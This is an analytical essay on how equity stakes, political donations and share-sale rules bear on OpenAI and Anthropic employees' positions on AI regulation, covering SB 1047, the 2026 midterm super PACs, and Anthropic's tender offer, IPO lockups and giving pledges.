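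Employees who did not sign the letter did not necessarily oppose the bill. Many will not have read it, and some may have wanted federal rules or a stricter law. Others may have supported it but not wanted to contradict their employer in public. An anonymous survey would have given a better picture of staff opinion, although the answers would have depended heavily on how the question was worded. The sponsors' press release claimed that 77% of California voters supported the bill, while a California Chamber of Commerce poll, whose wording included a warning about fines for small start-ups, found 28% support.

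At the three companies that opposed SB 1047, 37 current employees signed the letter supporting the bill and five signed the letter urging a veto. These counts do not show that supporters outnumbered opponents by seven to one, because opponents had less reason to sign. An OpenAI engineer who disliked the bill could leave the argument to the company's lobbyists, but one who supported it had to act to let Newsom know that the company did not speak for them.

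Even so, 37 employees publicly took a position their employers were lobbying against, although studies of political donations suggest that staff tend to follow their chief executive. They also had less protection than the signers of a larger letter in July 2026 on slowing AI development, which OpenAI's chief scientist signed (Fortune, 2026).

### What signing could have cost

One signature among 113 hardly changed the odds that Newsom would approve the bill, so an employee could expect signing to reduce the value of their shares by at most a few dollars. Signing therefore doesn't show that an employee would accept a lower share price for the sake of safety.

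A group can have more influence than this arithmetic suggests. The 13 people behind the "right to warn" letter apparently helped to widen a clause of the bill within two weeks, and without the first few signers there would have been no letter. Those who organised the September letter, or whose names attracted reporters, took on a larger share of any cost to shareholders. They also stood to benefit from the whistleblower clause, and signing probably helped signers' reputations among people who worry about AI risk.

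The argument that signing was risky depends on how an employer might respond, and it is strongest for current OpenAI employees who signed by name. OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened vested equity, had become public only four months earlier. The company had since withdrawn that threat, but it still decided when staff could sell. Employees who signed in September could expect another tender offer within months but could not be sure they would be allowed to take part.

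Signers also faced the more ordinary risk of being fired. An employee one year into a typical $2 million equity package would have had $1.5 million left to vest. A 1% chance of being fired over the letter would therefore mean an expected loss of $15,000 in equity, as well as salary. The consequences could be worse for someone on a work visa.

OpenAI also had strong reasons not to retaliate. The exit agreements had already embarrassed it, legislators were watching how it treated whistleblowers, and firing any of the 15 would have drawn press coverage. The signers could reasonably have put their risk well below 1%. Employees may still worry about quieter penalties that would be almost impossible to prove, such as a missed promotion or exclusion from an important project.

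The signers therefore took quite different risks. Former employees had no job to lose at the company they were contradicting, though some still needed its permission to sell their shares. Those who had moved to Anthropic were taking their new employer's side. Anonymous signers risked little unless someone leaked their names. Tech.co did not say how many signers were anonymous, but some of the 15 at OpenAI may have been. In June, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter had done so anonymously.

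### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He argued that smaller models in risky settings could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies facing "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, and that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while the bill could still be changed. Newsom then convened experts to propose a framework for regulating the largest models, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill, *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed that narrower bill on September 29, 2025.

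When the sponsors announced the veto, they offered reporters interviews with three former OpenAI employees: Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu.

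## Political donations by OpenAI and Anthropic staff

Political donations cost employees money, unlike signing the letter for SB 1047, and US political committees must report every sizeable gift with the donor's name and employer. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic gave millions of dollars to groups campaigning for or against AI regulation. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave by far the largest amount, $25 million, to opponents of state AI laws. Most of the identified gifts from other staff went to supporters of regulation, including a group set up partly to counter the one Brockman was funding.

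### The committees on each side

The Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 as the centre of a $100 million network that would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC had raised $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans therefore supplied about 99% of its money.

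Leading the Future passes some of this money to affiliates, including $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In 2025 the super PAC and the nonprofit ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Leading the Future denies wanting to stop all regulation and says it supports federal rules.

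Its main opponent is Public First, a super PAC with a Democratic affiliate called Jobs and Democracy and a Republican one called Defending Our Values. A connected nonprofit, Public First Action, campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $40 million in two instalments, in February and July 2026, on condition that it not use the money to influence elections. The staff totals below exclude these company gifts.

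OpenAI employees gave to two smaller super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. Democratic organisers launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with backing from tech workers and labour unions. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million group, but the group reported receiving only about $742,000 by the end of that month. Dream NYC supported a single candidate, Alex Bores, and started with $50,000 from Anthropic employee Daniel Ziegler, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

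Bores is a New York state legislator and the main author of the RAISE Act, which places safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. In June he narrowly lost the Democratic primary for a New York City seat in Congress. Fearn reports that pro-safeguard groups spent more than $19 million supporting him and that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million because it counts only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Staff at both companies also gave to Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

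### What the filings show

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compiled federal filings on both companies' staff from January 2025 to June 2026. Later figures come mostly from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and from *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which covers the third-quarter filings.

| Donors | Recipient | Given by June 30, 2026 | Latest figure | Reported by |
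|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman (OpenAI) | Leading the Future | $25 million | unchanged at September 30 | Fearn, Hashim and Irwin |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Public First | $1 million | unchanged at September 30 | Transformer |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million | unchanged at September 30 | Mission Local, Transformer |
| Daniel Ziegler (Anthropic) | Dream NYC | $790,000 | — | Mission Local |
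| OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 from 2 people | over $215,000 from 7 people | Mission Local, Fearn |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe (OpenAI) | Dream NYC | $200,000 | — | Mission Local |
| Anthropic employees | Alex Bores | $254,000 from 45 people | $263,000 | Mission Local, Transformer |
| OpenAI employees | Alex Bores | $86,000 from 16 people | — | Mission Local |
| Anthropic employees | Scott Wiener | $200,000 from 34 people | $202,000 | Mission Local, Transformer |
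| OpenAI employees | Scott Wiener | $93,000 from 17 people | — | Mission Local |

The direct gifts to Bores and Wiener look small because federal law caps what each donor can give a candidate at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election. The average OpenAI donor to Bores gave about $5,400 and the average Anthropic donor about $5,600, so many must have given the maximum or close to it.

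News reports disagree about the OpenAI gifts to Guardrails Alliance because some reporters counted gifts that had not yet appeared in a filing. Wired first reported the gifts in mid-July and put the total at more than $200,000. Fearn then reported in the magazine Inc. that seven current employees had given over $215,000. A month later, Mission Local reported just two donors and $205,000. The filing up to June 30 listed Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, at $200,000 and Gabriel Wu, a researcher, at $5,000. Guardrails Alliance told Wired that Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe had given $5,000 each and that at least three more employees would appear in later filings. About 93% of the known money came from Cerón Uribe.

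Leading the Future said the Brockmans would give it $50 million, and they paid half of that. Mission Local also gives a figure of $50 million, but that is the total they gave to two super PACs: $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Donald Trump.

The employer named in a filing can be out of date. An early version of Transformer's list of OpenAI donors includes Todor Markov and Cullen O'Keefe, who had both left OpenAI by the spring of 2025. They gave $11,700 of the roughly $103,000 that the list shows going to Bores and Wiener, so the totals for current OpenAI staff may be slightly too high.

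The nonprofits leave a bigger gap in the public record. Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, and Transformer traces about $15.4 million of it to Public First Action. None of that money could have come from Anthropic, given the condition the company set. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made the same argument about a smaller sum earlier in the year. Some of the unnamed donors may work at AI companies. An employee who opposed regulation and did not want colleagues to know could also have given to Build American AI without any public record of the donation.

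### The dispute inside OpenAI

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on the creation of the super PAC Leading the Future in 2025. Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Wired in February 2026 that his political gifts served OpenAI's mission, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI maintained that the super PAC was separate from the company. But Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's goals as OpenAI's because OpenAI's executives funded it. Politicians could therefore take Brockman's personal donation to represent the position of the company, and perhaps of its staff, including employees who favoured regulation.

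In May 2026, employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify OpenAI's links to the super PAC, one of them told Transformer. Staff had also been disappointed by OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI later withdrew its support and endorsed a much stricter bill. On May 28, Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money had come from him and his wife, Gizmodo reported.

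OpenAI released its own statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), on June 1. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, an article based on internal Slack messages, that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview that day. In the statement, the company said that it had not given to any super PAC and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It added that employees were free to donate in a personal capacity, so staff who disagreed with Brockman had that assurance in writing.

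Some employees welcomed the statement. Wolfe, who researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, noted that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides.

Transformer then published text messages that one of its reporters had received from Nathan Leamer, the head of the nonprofit Build American AI. Leamer named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI denied funding Build American AI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, the same mistake OpenAI had been trying to correct in Washington.

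About ten days after the company's statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him as saying he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, but The New York Times revealed it on September 30.

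Lovely credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. Hashim and Irwin also attribute the decision to a staff backlash, to which Transformer's own reporting had apparently contributed. Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had worked, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

There is also evidence that Brockman had his own doubts. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The second payment was also more than a month late when employees confronted Lehane in May, since Leading the Future had told the New York Times in February that it would arrive in the first quarter. Staff may have complained earlier, and a late payment is not a refusal, but the most plausible reading is that Brockman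 was already hesitating and his colleagues' anger led him to back out.

Brockman's equity cannot easily explain the change, because it gave him the same financial reason to oppose strict rules in June 2026 as when Leading the Future launched. It might explain the change if he had concluded that the super PAC was spending his money badly. Other backers also seem to have lost enthusiasm. The super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving to it. By then, it had endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions to defeat the Act's author.

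### Interest and conviction

Brockman's stake is large enough for self-interest to be a plausible motive. A rule that cut OpenAI's value by 2% would cost him $600 million, so a $25 million donation would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a rule by a little over 4 percentage points. That is a large effect to expect from one donation, but not an absurd one, since the donation made up a third of the budget of the industry's largest super PAC. Brockman may also sincerely believe that light regulation is best for OpenAI's mission, and the filings contain no evidence that would separate the two motives.

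The OpenAI employees who gave to the other side spent their own money to make strict rules more likely. Their donations probably had little effect on the value of their shares, since even $200,000 is a small part of what both sides spent on Bores alone. But the donors gave up that money, which makes a donation better evidence of conviction than a signature. Cerón Uribe told Wired that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

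These gifts also allow a rough comparison of the two companies. Their staff hold similar kinds of equity, but Amodei and Brockman gave to opposite sides. The identified donors at both companies gave mainly to supporters of regulation, so OpenAI's donors followed neither their financial interest nor Brockman, although employees at large listed companies often follow their leader's giving. However, Brockman isn't OpenAI's chief executive. Sam Altman, who is, unlike Brockman gave to the pro-regulation side, with $7,000 going to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to regulate AI development. OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

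Donations by Anthropic staff are harder to interpret than those by OpenAI staff. The Anthropic donors agreed with their chief executive and employer, so they risked nothing at work, and rules that burden less careful competitors might even raise the value of their shares. The OpenAI donors publicly opposed one of their company's most powerful people while OpenAI still controlled when they could sell their equity.

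Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that people with the skills to work at OpenAI or Anthropic are hard to replace, which gives them considerable power in the labour market. Li described the donors as workers with strong opinions, the information to act on them, money to give and "presumably" job security. This would explain why fear of retaliation did not stop them from donating. It cannot explain why they favour regulation, because an engineer who opposed it would be just as hard to replace and could also count on Brockman's approval.

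Li was describing donors, who are a small minority of staff. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees at the end of 2024, so its 17 donors to Wiener were less than 1% of staff even if the company had not grown since. Anthropic's 45 donors to Bores were a larger group but still a small part of the company. Many employees could not have given, because federal law forbids donations from foreign citizens who are not permanent residents. Employees who feared for their jobs or equity would also avoid a donation that put their name and employer in a public database.

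A few wealthy people gave most of the money, so the totals mainly reflect how strongly those few feel. Anthropic employees gave $5.29 million to political groups and candidates with some connection to AI, according to Transformer's tracker. Six people gave about three-quarters of it: Amodei, Ziegler, Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph. At OpenAI, Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000, about two-thirds of the roughly $640,000 that employees other than Brockman are known to have given to the pro-regulation groups and the candidates Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel.

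Smaller gifts come from a wider group of Anthropic employees, but they reveal less about the donors' views on regulation. In April 2026 the company set up AnthroPAC, a committee that takes voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year and gives to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees had made 384 contributions, averaging about $940, at the time of Transformer's count. Many companies run such committees, though OpenAI does not. An employee might contribute out of loyalty to Anthropic without having a firm view on AI laws.

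Google DeepMind's staff, who can sell their vested shares freely, gave in much the same way. Mission Local found at least $320,000 in federal donations from them, including $250,000 that one software engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave to Public First. At all three companies, a few committed donors gave most of the pro-regulation money, whatever kind of shares they held. This fits the idea that they held their views before they joined or formed them through their work on AI risk.

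Even so, the Brockmans gave Leading the Future about five times as much as the total identified gifts from the two companies' other staff, excluding Amodei's. AI companies and a small group of executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors before the elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The roughly $5 million from other staff equals less than 3% of that sum, which includes Anthropic's restricted gifts. At OpenAI, measuring staff opinion by dollars gives the opposite result from counting donors, and candidates for Congress are likely to notice the dollars first.

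### Whether share sales paid for the gifts

No public evidence connects any of these donations to a particular share sale. Filings list the donor's name, employer, date and amount, but not whether the money came from salary, savings or equity. Cerón Uribe had worked at OpenAI long enough to qualify for its October 2025 tender offer, but it is not public whether he took part. Giving $200,000 would be a large sacrifice for most people living on a salary, even an engineer's, so past share sales probably made possible some of the largest gifts.

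The dates of the Anthropic gifts suggest that the election calendar mattered more than any payout. Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending, lists Amodei's $1 million to Public First on May 4 and the four other large gifts between June 8 and June 11. They came to about $2.15 million. On June 12, Public First transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily on Bores in the last days before his primary. Public First then raised almost nothing from July to September. Donors who were simply giving away the proceeds of a share sale would have had no reason to choose that week.

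Of these donors, only Brockman and Markov have publicly disclosed a stake in OpenAI. Markov, the former researcher who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, said in 2025 that a large fraction of his life's savings was in its equity. He has since given $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy, whose filings list his employer as Meta. If he still held the equity when he donated, he was helping to elect people who might lower its value, though he no longer depended on OpenAI for his job.

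## Anthropic's 2026 share sale, giving pledges and stock market listing

Anthropic publicly asks for more regulation of AI, so its employees face a different conflict from those at OpenAI. An Anthropic engineer who supports a strict safety bill agrees with the company and has little reason to fear for their job or equity, but one who thinks the bill would severely damage the company's growth would have to contradict the chief executive. Fear could lead Anthropic's staff to overstate their support for regulation, while their wealth gives them a reason to support it less. Only those who want much stricter rules than the company does, such as a halt to development, are in the same position as OpenAI's internal critics.

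### The tender offer of February to April 2026

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on February 4 that Anthropic was preparing a tender offer for staff at a valuation of at least $350 billion. A funding round under way at the same time valued the company at $380 billion, but that included the cash investors had just put in, so staff were selling at about the price the investors had paid.

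Current and former employees could take part in the sale after one year at the company, whereas OpenAI had required two. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that outside investors would buy the shares and that Anthropic had arranged $5 billion to $6 billion for the purchase. When the sale ended in April, staff had sold less than the investors were willing to buy, because many preferred to keep their shares.

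Employees had good financial reasons to wait before selling their shares. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, based on figures in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the company's prospectus. Many employees could see that growth as it happened. By July investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so anyone who had sold in the spring had missed a large gain.

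Employees who kept their shares were also more exposed to future policy, because a later law on AI could change the value of their stock but not the money from a sale. Suppose an employee kept $1 million of stock instead of selling it in the tender offer, and its value then tripled. A rule that lowered the company's value by 2% would cost that person $60,000. Employees who expect strict regulation to hurt the company have more reason to sell, so those who kept the most stock may also have been the least worried about regulation.

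### The Pentagon dispute

During the tender offer, the greatest political threat to Anthropic's value came from the US government, which wanted fewer safety limits on Claude. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

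Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.1% of the $350 billion valuation, so losing it would hardly have affected the value of staff equity. The label was a much greater threat, because Hegseth maintained that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have ruled out some of its largest customers and the cloud companies that supply its computing power. Anthropic argued that the law gave him no such power and sued in March, telling the court that the government's actions could reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

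Some Anthropic employees praised the refusal online, but these posts are weak evidence of what the staff as a whole thought, because anyone who considered it reckless had an obvious reason not to post. Employees' reluctance to sell their shares is better evidence, since they had the chance to sell while the dispute was unresolved. It suggests that they did not expect the government to ruin the company. They may still have been unwilling to give up money for the two restrictions, because they may have expected rapid growth to outweigh any lost business.

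Employees of competing companies also took Anthropic's side. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. In March, more than 30 employees from both companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. OpenAI had already reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so its shareholders stood to gain if Anthropic lost government business. OpenAI staff who signed were therefore arguing against their financial interest, although one signature would hardly have changed the value of their equity. Google's employees were less clearly doing so. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, and its staff could reasonably fear that the government would treat Google the same way.

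### What staff owned at the listing

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The final version of the prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding stock options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units (RSUs). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) put their combined value at $232.5 billion at the offering price of $83, before costs and taxes. Staff had to pay an average of only $2.91 to exercise an option, so nearly all of the options' value was profit.

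Dividing the total by Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million each, but early recruits hold far more than recent ones. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited outside estimates that nearly every employee had become a millionaire on paper, with up to 2,800 holding more than $10 million and about 600 holding more than $100 million. If these estimates are roughly right, the typical employee had about $10 million.

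None of the RSUs in the total had met their vesting condition when the shares began trading. They were worth about $85 billion, more than a third of the pool. So even after the listing, an employee with several years of vesting ahead has a lot to lose by falling out with the company.

Staff also have some power over how Anthropic is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's public mission, appoints a majority of the board. Fortune has reported that its trustees may not directly own company stock, so they do not share employees' conflict of interest. But the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and they have the most to gain from a high share price.

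### Lockups and preset schedules

On the first day of trading, Anthropic let directors, officers and current and former employees, excluding the founders, sell up to 10% of their locked-up holdings, but made them wait to sell the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported this cap from an amended filing. The final prospectus put the maximum at 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares would be worth about $26 billion, more than four times as much as investors had offered to buy in the spring.

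| Date | What holders may sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | up to 315 million shares held by staff and directors other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026, and January 5, 2027 | up to 303 million more shares on each date |
| January 19 and February 2, 2027 | up to 353 million more on each date |
| After the results for 2026 | about 1.7 billion more |
| Up to 180 days after the prospectus of November 18 | end of the lockup for most holders |
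| Up to 365 days after the prospectus | end of the lockup for the seven founders |

The releases in the table from December onward cover other holders as well as staff. The last two dates could come sooner, depending on when Anthropic reports its results (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

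Unlike OpenAI's control over tender offers, Anthropic's lockups do not let a manager quietly leave one critic out, because the dates were published in advance and apply to whole groups of holders. If fear of being excluded from a sale was keeping anyone quiet, that pressure should have eased in November and should be almost gone by late spring. A rise in public criticism from longer-serving staff after that would be evidence that this fear had mattered. The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave, which would also free them to speak.

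Anthropic had considered a further restriction that would require every employee to sell shares on a preset schedule, according to a July report by The Information. 董 relayed the report in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The company had not decided at the time of the report. Such a schedule, known in US law as a 10b5-1 plan, fixes the dates, amounts and prices of a person's sales in advance, when they have no inside information. Companies normally use these plans for executives, and only 13% of the 100 large companies in one US share index require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through them.

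Part of the motive was apparently to preserve Amodei's habit of speaking openly to staff. The more employees know about the company's plans, the more easily they could break the law by trading on them. A preset schedule would stop an employee who learned of a hidden safety failure from rushing to sell before the news came out. But the employee would still have a reason to keep quiet, because a scheduled sale would bring in more money if the failure stayed secret until afterwards.

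### The midterm elections and the share price

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections of November 3, two weeks before Anthropic set its offering price. Technology shares fell the next day in what The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* called an "election-driven sell-off". They fell more sharply on November 5, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed that day's fall to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, and to the chance that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

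For an employee with $11 million in shares, a 5.5% fall would mean a loss of about $605,000, nearly three times the loss from a rule that lowers the company's value by 2%. Across Anthropic's $232.5 billion staff pool, the loss would be almost $13 billion. Anthropic had no quoted share price that day, so these sums only illustrate the scale, and the election explains only part of the fall. Even so, staff as a group clearly have a large financial stake in elections. If politics accounted for a tenth of the fall, their loss would be more than 200 times the roughly $5 million they gave to political groups and candidates.

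Most of investors' fears concerned issues other than safety testing, including limits on data centres. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's prospectus showed $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, and such limits could leave the company without the computing power it needs to earn that money back. An Anthropic employee can therefore support the safety rules the company favours and still have a financial reason to fear the politicians most likely to pass them. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Cameron that Anthropic's future could depend on how the elections affected AI regulation and the construction boom.

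The election's effect on Anthropic's valuation is uncertain. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, links the company's decision to settle for $1.5 trillion rather than $2 trillion to a loss of public support for AI during the campaign. But Parekh had reported on October 28, before the election, that some investors were already discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, which gave investors a reason unrelated to the election to pay less. After the election, the company proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and then sold the shares for $83, so demand was stronger than its bankers had expected.

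The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, counting stock options and other shares not yet issued. They closed that day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by Monday, November 23. On Tuesday they fell below the offering price, and on Wednesday they lost about another 8%, which implies a price of roughly $76 or less. To explain the fall, Tangermann cites higher inflation, new tariffs, turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia and investors' fear that the new Congress would slow the building of data centres.

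An employee whose shares were worth $11 million at the offering price had about $14.8 million when trading opened and no more than $10.1 million six days later. The lockup prevented staff from selling most of their shares during that time. Price swings of this size could affect views on regulation in either direction. They might make staff more anxious about further bad news, including a new law, or make a 2% loss seem trivial to someone who has just lost a third of their wealth in a week.

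Employees can avoid some of this risk by selling as soon as the rules allow. Shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, and The Information presented Cerebras employees' decision to hold their shares as a lesson for Anthropic's staff. Someone who sells most of their stock and buys an index fund will still care about AI policy, but mainly for the same reasons as other people with savings.

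### The founders' pledge and staff matching

Many of Anthropic's shareholders plan to give away much of their wealth. The seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to charitable causes. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that together they hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the offering price, 80% of their holdings comes to $112 billion. The estimate in the title is based on an earlier, lower share price.

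The founders are not obliged to fulfil their pledges, which Anthropic's prospectus described as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients. They could also fulfil them without losing control of the company. Through a special share, the founders collectively hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Each founder could give away up to 98% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing and still have a say in those votes.

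The founders also filed to sell about $280 million of shares each around the time of the listing, Tangermann reports. These sales amount to only 1.4% of their combined holdings and are compatible with the pledge, since the founders never promised to give everything away. The sales also give each founder enough cash to live comfortably whatever happens to the share price or to AI regulation.

About half of employees take part in a separate donation programme. According to plan documents filed with the prospectus, Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion. At that price, employees' own pledges equal about 9% of the value of their outstanding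 options and RSUs, so most of their wealth remains available to spend.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright, for later gifts to nonprofits or directly to groups of people. Its board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch gives the baseline as the $83 offering price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth about $42 billion at that price.

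| Commitment | Rough size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | revocable, with no legal duty to give |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion at $95 | firm once the shares reach a charity or donor-advised fund |
| Company matching | $53 billion at $95 | set out in filed plan documents; depends on staff pledges |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | shares already transferred, but Anthropic owns the fund and has set no timetable for gifts |

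Once a gift to a donor-advised fund is complete, the donor can recommend which charities receive the money but can't take it back. The charities may wait a long time for it, because the law sets no annual minimum for payments out of these funds. The lockup also delays many employees' gifts to the funds until spring.

### Whether giving the money away removes the conflict

If kept, the pledges reduce what the people who made them stand to gain personally. The average founder held about $20 billion of shares at the offering price and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%. A rule that lowered Anthropic's value by 2% would then cost such a founder about $80 million, compared with $400 million without the pledge. Most people would still call $80 million a large financial interest, though losing it would probably not change the life of someone with $3.9 billion left.

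The other $320 million of the loss would fall on the causes the founder meant to support. The pledge changes who would benefit from the shares, but a donor who sincerely wants to pay for malaria treatment or AI safety research still has a reason to want a high share price.

Matching makes this effect stronger. Suppose an employee with $11 million of stock pledges half of it, with a match of three shares for each one pledged. The employee keeps $5.5 million, and the chosen causes are due to receive $22 million. If a rule lowers the share price by 2%, the employee loses $110,000, compared with $220,000 without the pledge, but the causes lose $440,000. An employee who values the causes' money as much as their own therefore has more reason to oppose the rule after making the pledge than before.

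Let *S* be the value of the stake, *g* the fraction pledged, *m* the number of matching shares for each one pledged and *v* the fraction of value the rule destroys. The private loss is *v* × (1 − *g*) × *S*, and the loss to charity is *v* × *g* × (1 + *m*) × *S*. The total loss is *v* × *S* × (1 + *g* × *m*). A pledge leaves this total unchanged unless it is matched, in which case the total rises.

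A charitable motive for wanting a higher share price may also be harder to notice or resist than a selfish one. After the first $10 million or so, extra money makes little difference to most people's lives, which weakens the selfish motive, but some charities could use billions. An employee who would feel uneasy about opposing a safety law to get richer might also feel comfortable opposing it to protect money meant for the poor, and so might not notice that their reasoning is motivated.

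A donor can accept all of this and still support strict rules. Some of the causes Anthropic's staff are likely to fund exist to make AI safer, and a law may do that more cheaply than grants could. By TechCrunch's method, the staff pledges, matching shares and Public Benefit Fund were together worth about $144 billion at the November 23 price. A 2% fall would cut that by about $2.9 billion. Someone who thinks a law would noticeably lower the chance of a catastrophe would probably consider the loss worthwhile, because it is doubtful that $2.9 billion in donations could achieve as much. The conflict should most worry donors who give mainly to unrelated causes and think the risks from AI are small.

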